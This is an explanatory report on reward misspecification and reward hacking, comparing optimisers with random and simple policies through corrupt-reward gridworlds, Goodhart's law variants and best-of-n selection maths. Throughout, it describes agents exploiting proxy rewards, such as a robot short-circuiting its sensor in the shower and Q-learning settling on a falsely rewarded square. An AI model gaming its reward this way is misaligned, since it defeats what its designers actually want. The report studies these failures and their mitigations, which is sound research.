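# When a random or simple policy beats an optimiser on a misspecified reward

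## Proxy rewards, random policies and what it means for one policy to beat another

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score an artificial agent maximises and the outcome its designers want. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they settle for something they can measure. An agent that searches hard for a high score tends to find ways to raise it that don't produce the outcome they want. Sometimes this leaves the designers worse off than if the agent had acted at random. Often the agent becomes less useful than it was earlier in training but still does better than a random policy would. Most published results establish only this milder outcome.

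*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot's job is to clean, the true reward is the cleanliness of the house and the proxy reward is the sensor reading. The robot's environment consists of the states it can be in (which room it occupies, where the dirt lies), the actions it can take, and the rules by which an action turns one state into the next. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A policy's return is the total reward over the robot's working life, averaged over chance outcomes. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, which keeps the sum finite.) Every policy therefore has a true return and a proxy return.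 An optimiser is any process that searches for the policy with the highest proxy return, which in this example is to walk to the shower and stay there. A maximiser is an optimiser that finds that policy.

A robot that moved around the rooms at random with its brushes running would clean a little, so it would beat the robot in the shower on true return. This report is about comparisons of that kind, and both "random" and "beat" have several meanings in the literature.

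### What counts as a random policy

The simplest random policy picks each action with equal probability at every step. Researchers often use its score as a zero point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how a 2015 study of game-playing agents by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues set 0 at the score of uniformly random actions and 1 at the score of a human. The paper also explains why this zero point varies between environments. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that pressed buttons at random would hardly alter a human-built city, so its value would be just below that of doing nothing. In other environments, random actions could change the state radically for the worse.

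An agent that follows a fixed policy, drawn at random once, behaves quite differently from one that picks a random action at every step. In an endless corridor where the agent can step left or right from each cell, an agent taking uniformly random actions takes 100 steps on average to get ten cells from its starting point. A fixed random policy instead assigns each cell a direction in advance by coin toss. An agent following it keeps going one way until it reaches a cell that sends it back, then moves between two cells for ever. It gets ten cells away only if ten directions in a row agree, which happens in one draw out of 512. If there is a cliff ten cells away, the agent taking random actions will eventually reach it, but the agent following the fixed policy almost never will.

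In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use an untrained neural network with random weights as their typical "uninformed policy", meaning one that carries no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network will most likely fall over and lie there, which they class as "useless but benign". Their formal reference value is the return of the *best* uninformed policy, not an average one. Showing that a maximiser falls below this value is a weaker result than showing that it falls below a typical random network, unless all uninformed policies do about equally well, which they expect in the cases they have in mind.

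Random weights in the policy also differ from random weights in the reward. A highly capable robot that maximises a reward function given by an untrained network purposefully pursues an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be catastrophic, since the states that score highest on an arbitrary function may be very different from the world people live in.

Finally, "random" can mean a sample from a competent base policy, such as a model of human driving or a language model before its last round of tuning. The actions are still chosen by chance, but from sensible options. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares optimised policies with a base policy of this sort. In its traffic simulator, the base policy imitates ordinary drivers, and the optimised cars, whose proxy reward is average speed, block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway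 flows freely. The optimised cars do worse than the base policy, but this comparison doesn't show whether they also do worse than cars that accelerate and brake at random.

Another group consists of simple policies that involve no randomness, such as doing nothing, following a hand-written rule or handing every decision to a person. Doing nothing and acting at random often give similar results. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid performs as it did before. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but it would need considerable competence even to write a change that its human colleagues would accept. The results are similar only when the system runs acceptably without the agent, which is not true of a car at motorway speed, where doing nothing is among the worst policies.

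### Three senses of "beats"

The claim that one policy beats another usually means that the first has a higher expected true return, which ignores how much the returns vary. An optimiser that gains 10 units 95% of the time and loses 100 units the other 5% has an expected return of 4.5, so it beats a robot that stands still and always scores 0. But someone who wants the policy that does less harm, whatever either achieves, may well choose the robot.

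Talk of harm needs a zero point, and the best possible return is a poor one, because a policy can fall far short of the best and still be a great help. Marklund and colleagues propose the "baseline value", the true return if nobody deploys the agent at all. Anything below it is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental in this sense but hardly a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the "orthogonal value": the true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designers want, as though the benefits of past human effort had vanished. With B for the baseline value and O for the orthogonal value, a return V is catastrophic to degree η (a number between 0 and 1) if

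V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

In a toy grid where both can be calculated, B is about 7.8 and O is exactly 0. A policy with a true return of 3.9 is then catastrophic to degree one half, although a reader who saw only that positive return might think it respectable. On this scale, random behaviour in a stable world can be harmless even if it achieves nothing of value.

In the last sense, one policy beats another if it has lower worst-case regret. A policy's regret is the true return it loses compared with the best policy for that environment, and its worst-case regret is the largest such loss across all the environments the designers consider possible. Suppose a robot must spend the day in either the bathroom or the kitchen. Its sensor reads 1 in the bathroom and 0 in the kitchen, and is either right or exactly backwards. A robot that maximises the sensor reading goes to the bathroom. Its regret is 0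 if the sensor is right and 1 if it is backwards, so its worst-case regret is 1. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 in either case, so it beats the maximiser on worst-case regret. But if the sensor is right four times out of five, the maximiser has the higher average true return, at 0.8 compared with 0.5.

The coin's advantage here is also the largest possible when the designers can rule nothing out. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every pattern of sensor error is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and the errors change so that the sensor readings stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and its true returns in the two always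 add up to the number of steps, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. To reduce the worst-case regret further, the designers must know something about where the errors lie.

Whether a proxy is "hackable" is a separate question from any of these comparisons. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if an increase in expected proxy return can never bring a decrease in expected true return. They show that, when all policies including randomised ones are allowed, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable, including proxies whose maximiser earns a high true return. A proxy counts as hackable if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not that pair includes the maximiser or a random policy. Laidlaw and colleagues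 use a definition closer to the present subject, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy's true return drops below that of the base policy. How serious that is depends on how good the base policy was.

### Three possible outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy score weights each answer's true value at 60 per cent and a spurious feature at 40 per cent, and answer C gets full marks on the spurious feature.

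| Answer | True value | Proxy score | Probability under the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The maximiser picks C, which has the lowest true value of the three answers, 0.4. A single sample from the base policy averages 0.743 and a uniform pick among the three answers averages 0.633, so the maximiser does worse than both. If C is removed, the maximiser picks A and gets 0.9, while both random policies average 0.75. The proxy scores of A and B are unchanged, so the result reverses only because a bad answer with an inflated proxy score is no longer available.

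A designer who tested this proxy beforehand on the base policy's answers would have had little warning. The correlation between proxy score and true value over those answers is about 0.88, because C hardly ever appears. If the three answers are weighted equally, the correlation is exactly zero. A high correlation under one policy reflects the answers that policy usually gives, and the maximiser gives a different one.

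The same three answers show why overoptimisation, where more proxy reward brings less true reward, need not take an agent below the random level. Instead of always choosing the highest-scoring answer, an optimiser can draw several answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The average true value peaks at 0.844 with four draws, then falls because C is chosen too often. It is below the single-draw average of 0.743 by nineteen draws, and below the uniform-pick average of 0.633 by thirty-eight. From five to eighteen draws, each extra draw lowers the average, but the optimiser still beats both a single draw and a uniform pick, so the decline over that range doesn't show that random answers are better.

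Some optimisers stop in the middle stretch. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes a similar example with five outputs, where the average true value is 0.3085 for a sample from the base policy and 0.38 for a uniform pick. One method gradually shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs. Its true value peaks near 0.666 and falls by two fifths to 0.398 at the strongest setting, which is still above both random levels. Keeping the best of up to 4,096 draws, with the same outputs and proxy, peaks near 0.680 and then falls to 0.100. The methods differ less than these endpoints suggest, since the gradual method would also end at 0.100 if its strength increased without limit. The strength of optimisation can matter as much as the size of the proxy's error. The exploited output can also be a common one. When Wahi moves the largest scoring error to the output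 that the base policy produces half the time, both methods lose true value from the outset.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The principle behind these examples is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The law predicts that a measure will stop tracking its goal under pressure, but not how low the goal will fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that which form occurs depends on the tails of the error. Even in the strong form, the goal can fall from a high point and remain above what a random policy achieves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes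 a stricter definition of the strong case, in which the expected value of the goal falls to its lowest possible value as the proxy rises towards its maximum. The optimiser must then eventually lose to any random policy that ever does better than the minimum. In the weak case, the goal only stays short of its maximum, so the optimiser may still beat random behaviour by a wide margin.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of the collapse, which differ in whether they can make an optimiser do worse than a random policy.

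In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the top scores are partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will disappoint anyone who expected its skill to match its height, but it should still beat a team chosen at random. The same holds for any noise that is independent of the goal, because an option with more of the goal is more likely to clear the selector's threshold. The options that clear it are therefore at least as good on average as a random pick.

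Extremal Goodhart can make an optimiser do worse than a random policy. The search moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as it does when the maximiser picks answer C. How badly the optimiser does depends on what that region contains. *Embedded Agency* stresses that the breakdown can be invisible under weak optimisation and appear only once the optimisation is strong.

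Causal Goodhart arises when the agent's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering the marks. The pupils learn no less than they would have otherwise, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that in a related case, training in test-taking skills, the overall outcome need not be worse than with no optimisation. The robot in the shower is another example. It leaves the house as dirty as if it had never switched on, so it ties with doing nothing and loses to random behaviour only because random behaviour happens to clean a little. A causal failure is worse than doing nothing when the intervention itself damages the goal, for instance if the shower floods the bathroom.

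In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals respond to the proxy once they know it counts. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, of doubtful historical accuracy, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the story, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the scheme produced more cobras than there had been before the bounty, so the authorities would have done better to offer no bounty at all.

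## A gridworld where the maximiser settles on a falsely rewarded square

Everitt and colleagues tested a version of the house robot's problem on a board of 25 squares, including a falsely rewarded one, using several learning algorithms. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent about nine tenths of its time on the false square, and its average true reward was close to zero. They didn't run a purely random walk for comparison, but the board is small enough to calculate what one would earn. With one goal square, a random walk would earn about twelve times as much true reward as Q-learning.

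### The corrupt-reward model

The model starts from an ordinary environment with finitely many states, in which each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. It adds a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where the sensor works, C_s returns the true reward. In the shower it returns 1, whatever the true reward is. A state is corrupt if its observed and true rewards differ.

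Corruption is harder to deal with than noise because it doesn't average out over repeated visits. A corrupt state gives the same wrong reading every time, so further visits only make the agent more certain of it. The agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no independent reading to check it against.

A policy in this model can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, including past rewards. A learning algorithm therefore counts as a single policy, so the theorems later in this section apply to agents that learn as well as to fixed rules.

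### Five agents on 25 squares

The board is a five-by-five grid. The corrupt square has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The observed reward is correct on every other square. It is 0.9 on each of the one, two or four goal squares and 0.1 on the rest. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A move into a wall earns 0 and leaves the agent where it was. Reaching a goal doesn't reset the board, so the best policy is to walk to a goal square and stay there, earning 0.9 per step.

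Q-learning estimates the total future observed reward for each square and action, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. In this experiment it took the action with the highest estimate nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. Softmax Q-learning can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimates. The other three agents are quantilisers, which explore the board, pick at random among the squares whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stay on the square they picked. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps per run.

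The table gives the average observed reward per step, followed by the average true reward per step. The random-walk row is the author's own calculation, and its ranges cover every placement of the special squares.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.0085 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
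| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |
| Random walk (calculated) | 0.12–0.15 / 0.10–0.11 | 0.14–0.18 / 0.12–0.15 | 0.19–0.25 / 0.16–0.21 |

Observed and true reward differ only on the false square, where they differ by exactly 1. Subtracting true reward from observed reward therefore gives the share of steps on which an agent collected the false reward. For Q-learning with one goal, this is 91.4%. The remaining 8.6% of steps, at 0.1 each, would bring in 0.0086, almost exactly the true reward in the table. Nearly all of Q-learning's true reward thus came from the random tenth of its actions, which sometimes moved it onto an empty square. Without those random actions, it would have stayed on the false square and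 earned no true reward.

### What a random walk earns

The random walk picks each of the five actions with probability 1/5. It is as likely to step from one square to its neighbour as to step back again, so in the long run it visits all 25 squares equally often. It can collect a square's reward by arriving from any of the square's n neighbours or by choosing to stay there, and each of these n + 1 events happens on one step in 125. The average true reward per step is therefore the sum, over all squares, of

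Ṙ(s) × (n(s) + 1) / 125,

where n is 2 in a corner, 3 along an edge and 4 elsewhere. A board of empty squares would give 0.084. Each goal adds between 0.019 and 0.032, depending on how close it is to a wall, and the false square takes away at most 0.004. With one goal the total lies between 0.099 and 0.114. With two goals it lies between 0.118 and 0.146, and with four between 0.157 and 0.210.

The walk earns more true reward than Q-learning on every board, by a factor of about 12 with one goal, about 4 with two and around 20 with four. Extra goals help the walk because it comes across them by chance, but they hardly help Q-learning, which stays on the false square however many goals there are. The walk also beats softmax on every board, although by less. Softmax, the more random of the two learners, earns more true reward than Q-learning each time, so in this gridworld true reward rises as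 the agent relies less on its estimates.

The quantilisers beat the walk in eight of their nine cells, mostly by a wide margin. The exception, the quantiliser with δ = 0.8 and one goal, earned 0.049, about half as much as the walk. By its definition it should have done much better, because with one goal only the goal and the false square clear any of the three thresholds, and an even choice between them would give a true reward of about 0.45. The subtraction shows that the one-goal quantilisers spent 46%, 81% and 93% of their steps on the false square as δ rose, so at the two higher thresholds they must have settled there far more often than an even choice would imply. With two and four goals, an even choice would give 0.60 and 0.72, close to the measured values.

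Individual quantiliser runs vary widely around these averages. A quantiliser that picks a goal earns about 0.9 per step, and one that picks the false square earns about 0. With two goals, roughly one run in three should end on the false square and earn less than the random walk, even though the quantiliser's average is four times the walk's. Over a long run, the walk always earns close to its average.

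A second board gives a similar result, with a smaller gap. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) uses a 5×5 grid on which the true reward rises from 6 near the starting corner to 10 in the opposite corner. The other two corners show a reward of 11 but are worth 6. A learner that saw the corrupt rewards went straight to one of these corners and collected a true total of 48, compared with 64 for the best policy. The totals fit an episode of eight steps, and no square is worth less than 6, so 48 is the lowest total any policy can get. A random walk would average about 50.3, according to a calculation made for this report. It beats the learner by only 2.3 because eight random steps rarely lead far from the start, where rewards are low.

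### When the maximiser wins

Q-learning earns less true reward than the random walk because the falsely rewarded square's observed reward is 0.1 higher than a goal's. If that observed reward were 0.8 instead of 1, the error would still be large, but a goal would have the highest observed reward. A Q-learner that spent the same share of its time at that goal would earn a true reward of about 0.83, against 0.10 to 0.11 for the random walk. A maximiser's true return depends on which square has the highest observed reward, and errors on other squares have little effect on it.

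The random walk would earn the same in both cases because it ignores the readings. Its return depends only on the true rewards and the squares it happens to visit. Those squares are not always harmless, and Everitt and colleagues also describe an environment in which most random actions lead into the false state.

Discounting also affects whether the maximiser leaves a goal for the false square. With rewards shrinking by a factor of 0.9 per step, staying on a goal for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Leaving for a false square d moves away is worth 1 + 9 × 0.9^(d−1), or 9.1 for two moves and 8.3 for three. A perfect maximiser of this discounted reward would therefore leave a goal only if the false square were at most two moves away. Q-learning's random steps probably helped move it off goals farther from the false square. An agent that gave all future steps equal weight would leave from any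 distance, because it would eventually make up the reward it lost on the way.

### Why no agent can beat a random one everywhere

The designers of this board know that only one square is corrupt. If they could not rule out any form of corruption, the earlier bound would apply, and no policy would have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation, and the corruption function allows a full proof.

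In the mirror image μ⁻ of an environment μ, the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward there is

C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

the same as in μ, so the agent behaves identically in both. A policy with a true return of G over t steps in μ therefore has a true return of t − G in μ⁻.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get in μ. The policy's regret in μ is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible return is t − m, so the policy's regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. If μ is the environment in which M − m is largest, then M − m is the worst-case regret of the worst policy, which completes the proof.

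By the same pairing, if an optimiser's true return is 10 higher than a random agent's in μ, it is 10 lower in μ⁻. Someone who thinks each environment is exactly as likely as its mirror image must therefore expect a true return of t/2 from every policy. This is what Everitt and colleagues mean when they conclude that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". By the same argument, a random agent can't outperform any other agent on average.

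The coin toss between bathroom and kitchen halved the maximiser's worst-case regret, but with more rooms the advantage can be tiny. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of 25 rooms and stay there, and only one room gives any true reward. A maximiser with a misleading sensor loses the full reward at every step, while an agent that picks a room at random at each step loses 24/25 of it on average. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because whatever the sensor readings, the agent spends at most 1/25 of its time in at least one of the rooms, and that room may be the only good one.

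In the mirror image of the one-goal board, the false square's reading is correct and every other square's reading is wrong. Empty squares are worth 0.9 but read 0.1, while the goal is worth 0.1 but reads 0.9. Collisions with the wall have to count as a separate state. Q-learning would earn about 0.99 per step on this board, and the random walk about 0.89. Few designers would think a sensor as likely to be wrong on 24 squares as on one. But anyone who considers the original board more likely than its mirror image has made an assumption about the corruption, and the theorem then no longer implies a tie.

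### Treating reward as evidence

An agent might avoid the false square by treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximising its best estimate of that. It starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it explores. If it concludes that a high observed reward is probably false, it stays away from that square.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward, even in an easy environment. The environment has at most a few corrupt states and no traps, and the agent can stay in any state. Good states are also common. In the conference version, at least half of the states must be worth 1/2 or more, and at least a third must be worth 2/3 or more.

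Five states are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the agent can move directly between any two of them and finds that they read 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It believes that most readings are correct, so it settles in the state that reads 1. Now suppose two of the readings are swapped, so the state that reads 1 is worth 0.2 and the state that reads 0.2 is worth 1. The agent has seen the same readings, so it makes the same choice and earns 0.2 per step instead of 1. Looking again doesn't help, because the readings never change. A more suspicious agent might prefer the state that reads 0.8, but then the swap could involve that state instead. Almost any set of starting beliefs eventually leads the agent to prefer one state, and there is always a possible environment in which that state is the worst.

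With n states, the agent that weighs the evidence and the agent that maximises observed reward both have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. An agent that picks a state at random at every step does better. By the assumption about good states, the worst state is worth at least 1/n, the second worst at least 2/n, and so on. The average is therefore at least (n + 1)/(2n), slightly more than one half, so the random agent's regret is at most half of the other agents' worst case. In the example, the random agent earns 0.6 per step, compared with 0.2 for the agent that weighs the evidence. With 25 states, their worst-case rewards would be 0.52 and 0.04 per step.

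This result concerns the worst case. If the five readings are correct, the agent that weighs the evidence earns 1 and the random agent still earns 0.6. If these are the only two possibilities, the random agent has the higher average only when the swap is more likely than not. An agent that maximises expected true reward has, by definition, the highest average return of any policy under its own beliefs, so a random agent can beat it on average only if those beliefs are wrong.

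### What an agent must know to beat a random one

The simplest useful assumption is that the observed reward never differs from the true reward by more than some amount ε. A maximiser then loses at most 2ε per step compared with the best policy, because it may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. On the one-goal board, this would guarantee that the maximiser beats the random walk as long as ε was below about 0.39. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption and reject it because it fails in all of their motivating examples, such as the shower, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward may be 0.

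They prefer to let the agent check one reading of a reward against another. If a state's reward is visible from more than 2q states, and at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote always gives the true value. A single reading is enough if it comes from a state the designers know to be safe. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers only one reading of each reward, from the state itself, so a single corrupt state can make it fail.

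Mancuso and colleagues assume instead that true rewards change gradually between nearby states and that false rewards appear as spikes. On their board, the true rewards of neighbouring squares differ by at most 1, so a corner with an observed reward of 11 beside squares with 6 or 7 must be corrupt. Their algorithm marks such states and replaces each observed reward with the lowest value consistent with the state's neighbours. An agent using it reached the best possible total of 64, though it needed about twice as many episodes as a learner that saw the true rewards. The method would be fragile on Everitt and colleagues' board, where the reward is 0.8 above its neighbours at a real goal and 0.9 above at the false square, because the designers would have to know that the threshold belonged between those two numbers.

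*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports that deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions, exploits false rewards in four gridworlds. In one of them, the task is to collect diamonds, worth 1 per step, and avoid rocks, worth −1. Flipping a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10 but leaves their true reward at −1. An agent that flips the switch and collects only rocks earns less true reward than one that does nothing.

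Their remedy is to filter the experiences the agent learns from. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, the filter trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the reward estimates learned so far. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the filter depends on starting data that contains no exploits. In a gridworld where the agent has to push a box upwards, 300 training steps on an exploit-free version were enough for all ten runs to avoid the exploit. Without that training, the filtered agent did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning.

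On a small board, the agent can reach every square, so the designers could solve the problem by naming one goal square, which takes fewer than five bits of information. Marklund and colleagues argue that complex environments require enormously more information, because the designers can't tell in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about and so have to describe enough good outcomes for at least one to be achievable. If any particular outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the minimum amount of information is about a million times what it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, which reduces the information needed only if a whole group of similar outcomes is more achievable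 than any single member.

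## Picking the best-scoring option from many: which errors make the winner worse than a random pick

The simplest optimiser draws n options at random from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Employers choose among job applicants in much this way, and AI developers use the method, called best-of-n sampling, to choose among a language model's answers. Let V be an option's true value and X the error in its score, so that its score is U = V + X. When n is 1, the result is a random pick, so the expected true value at n = 1 is the baseline for every larger n.

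If the errors are independent of true value, the winner is on average at least as good as a random pick, however large the errors are and however many options the optimiser draws. The winner is worse on average than a random pick only if worse options are more likely to get very high scores.

### The same errors, distributed in two ways

Suppose half of the applicants for a job are competent, with a true value of 1, and the other half are worth 0. In an interview, every competent applicant correctly scores 1. One in five of the incompetent applicants talks brilliantly and scores 2, while the rest score −0.5. The errors average zero within each group, so the interview isn't biased. The correlation between score and true value is 0.58, which most employers would consider good.

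The winner among n applicants is competent if at least one applicant is competent and none is a brilliant talker. The probability of this, 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ, is also the winner's expected value. It rises from 0.5 with one applicant to 0.665 with three, then falls, and with seven or more it is below the 0.5 expected from a random pick. An employer who interviewed 50 people would almost certainly hire a brilliant talker who couldn't do the job.

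In a second interview, the same errors occur in the same proportions, but they don't depend on competence. Every applicant has a 10% chance of a score that is 2 too high, a 40% chance of one that is 0.5 too low and a 50% chance of an accurate one. The correlation between score and competence is still 0.58.

| Applicants interviewed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected value, errors tied to competence | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
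| Winner's expected value, independent errors | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

With the second interview, picking the top scorer never does worse than picking at random. The result dips between 4 and 13 applicants because some incompetent applicants now have lucky errors, score 2, and beat competent applicants with accurate scores. With more applicants, a competent one is likely to have the same luck and score 3, which no incompetent applicant can match. Independent errors can therefore produce overoptimisation without making the result worse than random.

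### Why independent errors can't make the winner worse than random

An option wins if all n − 1 of its rivals score lower. Let F(u) be the probability that a single rival scores below u. An option with true value v then wins with probability

p(v) = E[F(v + X)ⁿ⁻¹],

where the average is over the possible errors. If the errors have the same distribution at every true value, a higher v means a higher score whatever the error turns out to be. So p(v) never falls as v rises.

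Averaged over all options, the chance of winning is 1/n. The winner's expected value is therefore E[V p(V)] divided by 1/n, which rearranges to

E[value of winner] = E[V] + n × Cov(V, p(V)).

The first term is what a random pick is worth. The covariance can't be negative when p never falls. To see this, draw two independent true values, V and V′. The product (V − V′)(p(V) − p(V′)) is never negative, because the larger value has at least as good a chance of winning, and the average of this product is twice the covariance. (If several options can tie for first place, choosing among them at random leaves the argument intact.)

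The formula for the winner's value still holds when errors depend on true value, provided p(v) averages over the errors that options of that value have. The winner is worse than a random pick exactly when the covariance is negative, so the chance of winning must fall as true value rises over at least part of the range. This can happen even if bad options don't have higher errors on average. In the first interview, the average error was zero in both groups and only the spread differed. When there are many rivals, an option can win only if its error is at the top of the spread.

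If true value and error are jointly normal, the winner's expected value is E[V] + ρσe, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value, σ is the standard deviation of true value, and e is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand). The winner then beats a random pick on average if ρ is positive and does worse if ρ is negative. A designer could estimate ρ by checking a random sample of options, but the first interview shows that this check can mislead badly when the distribution has another shape.

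### How much selection gains when errors are independent

Independence guarantees that selection does no harm, but selection may still help very little. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about penalties for departing from the base policy, but it also analyses an optimiser that sets a threshold and picks at random among the options that score above it. A threshold that one option in a thousand exceeds is about as selective as taking the best of a thousand.

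Kwa and colleagues prove that the result of selecting options that score above a threshold depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense called subexponential) and true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected true value of the selected options returns to E[V], the expected value of a random pick, as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the optimiser ends up level with a random pick, not below it. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

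A small calculation shows the gains disappearing. Let true value be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Among options that score at least a + 1, for any a of 1 or more, the expected true value is

(a + 1) / (2a + 1).

A random pick has an average true value of 0.5. The average is 0.667 for the top-scoring 38% of options, 0.524 for the top one in 1,150, and 0.502 for the top one in a million. To score at least 101, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 101, while an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 100. Errors of at least 100 are only 3% more common than errors of at least 101, so true value makes almost no difference to which options score that high.

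With normally distributed errors, an error of at least four standard deviations is about 110 times as common as one of at least five. An option whose true value is one standard deviation higher needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so it has a large advantage, which grows as the score needed to win rises.

Exponential errors lie between these cases, because an error one unit larger is always rarer by the same factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value stops changing once the score threshold is high enough. If true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected true value levels off at 0.58 when the average error is 1, and at 0.81 when the average error is 0.2.

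El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran numerical calculations with log-normal errors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before, much as in the second interview. The second rise can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal in this example can't exceed 1. Under those conditions, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the goal's expected value must eventually return to that of a random pick.

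When errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as the strong form of Goodhart's law, although the goal only falls back to its average before optimisation. They suggest that selection can become counterproductive when it keeps less than about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options. For ρ = 0.99 this means stopping at the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is meant to stop an optimiser before the goal starts to fall. With independent errors, an optimiser that ignored it would lose some or all of its gains but still do no worse than random.

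### When errors depend on true value

It is hard to believe that error is independent of true value in most of the cases that worry people. Someone assessing research proposals may judge honest ones about right, with errors in both directions. But a proposal written to manipulate the assessor will get a high rating whatever its merits, and such proposals are seldom good. The errors are then largest in a particular region of the options, where true value can be very different from the average. A score that leaves out something people value, the subject of the next section, is another source of dependence. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

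Kwa and colleagues also show that a small change to the errors can remove the guarantee of growing gains. Suppose true value follows a standard bell curve and the errors follow an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The expected true value of options scoring above a bar then grows without limit, at about a fifth of the height of the bar. If the error is removed from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1, the score becomes more accurate, but the gains stop growing, because extreme scores now come almost entirely from options between −1 and 1 with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because options worth 1 need the smallest error to clear the bar among those that still have errors. The optimiser still beats a random pick, but only by a small amount.

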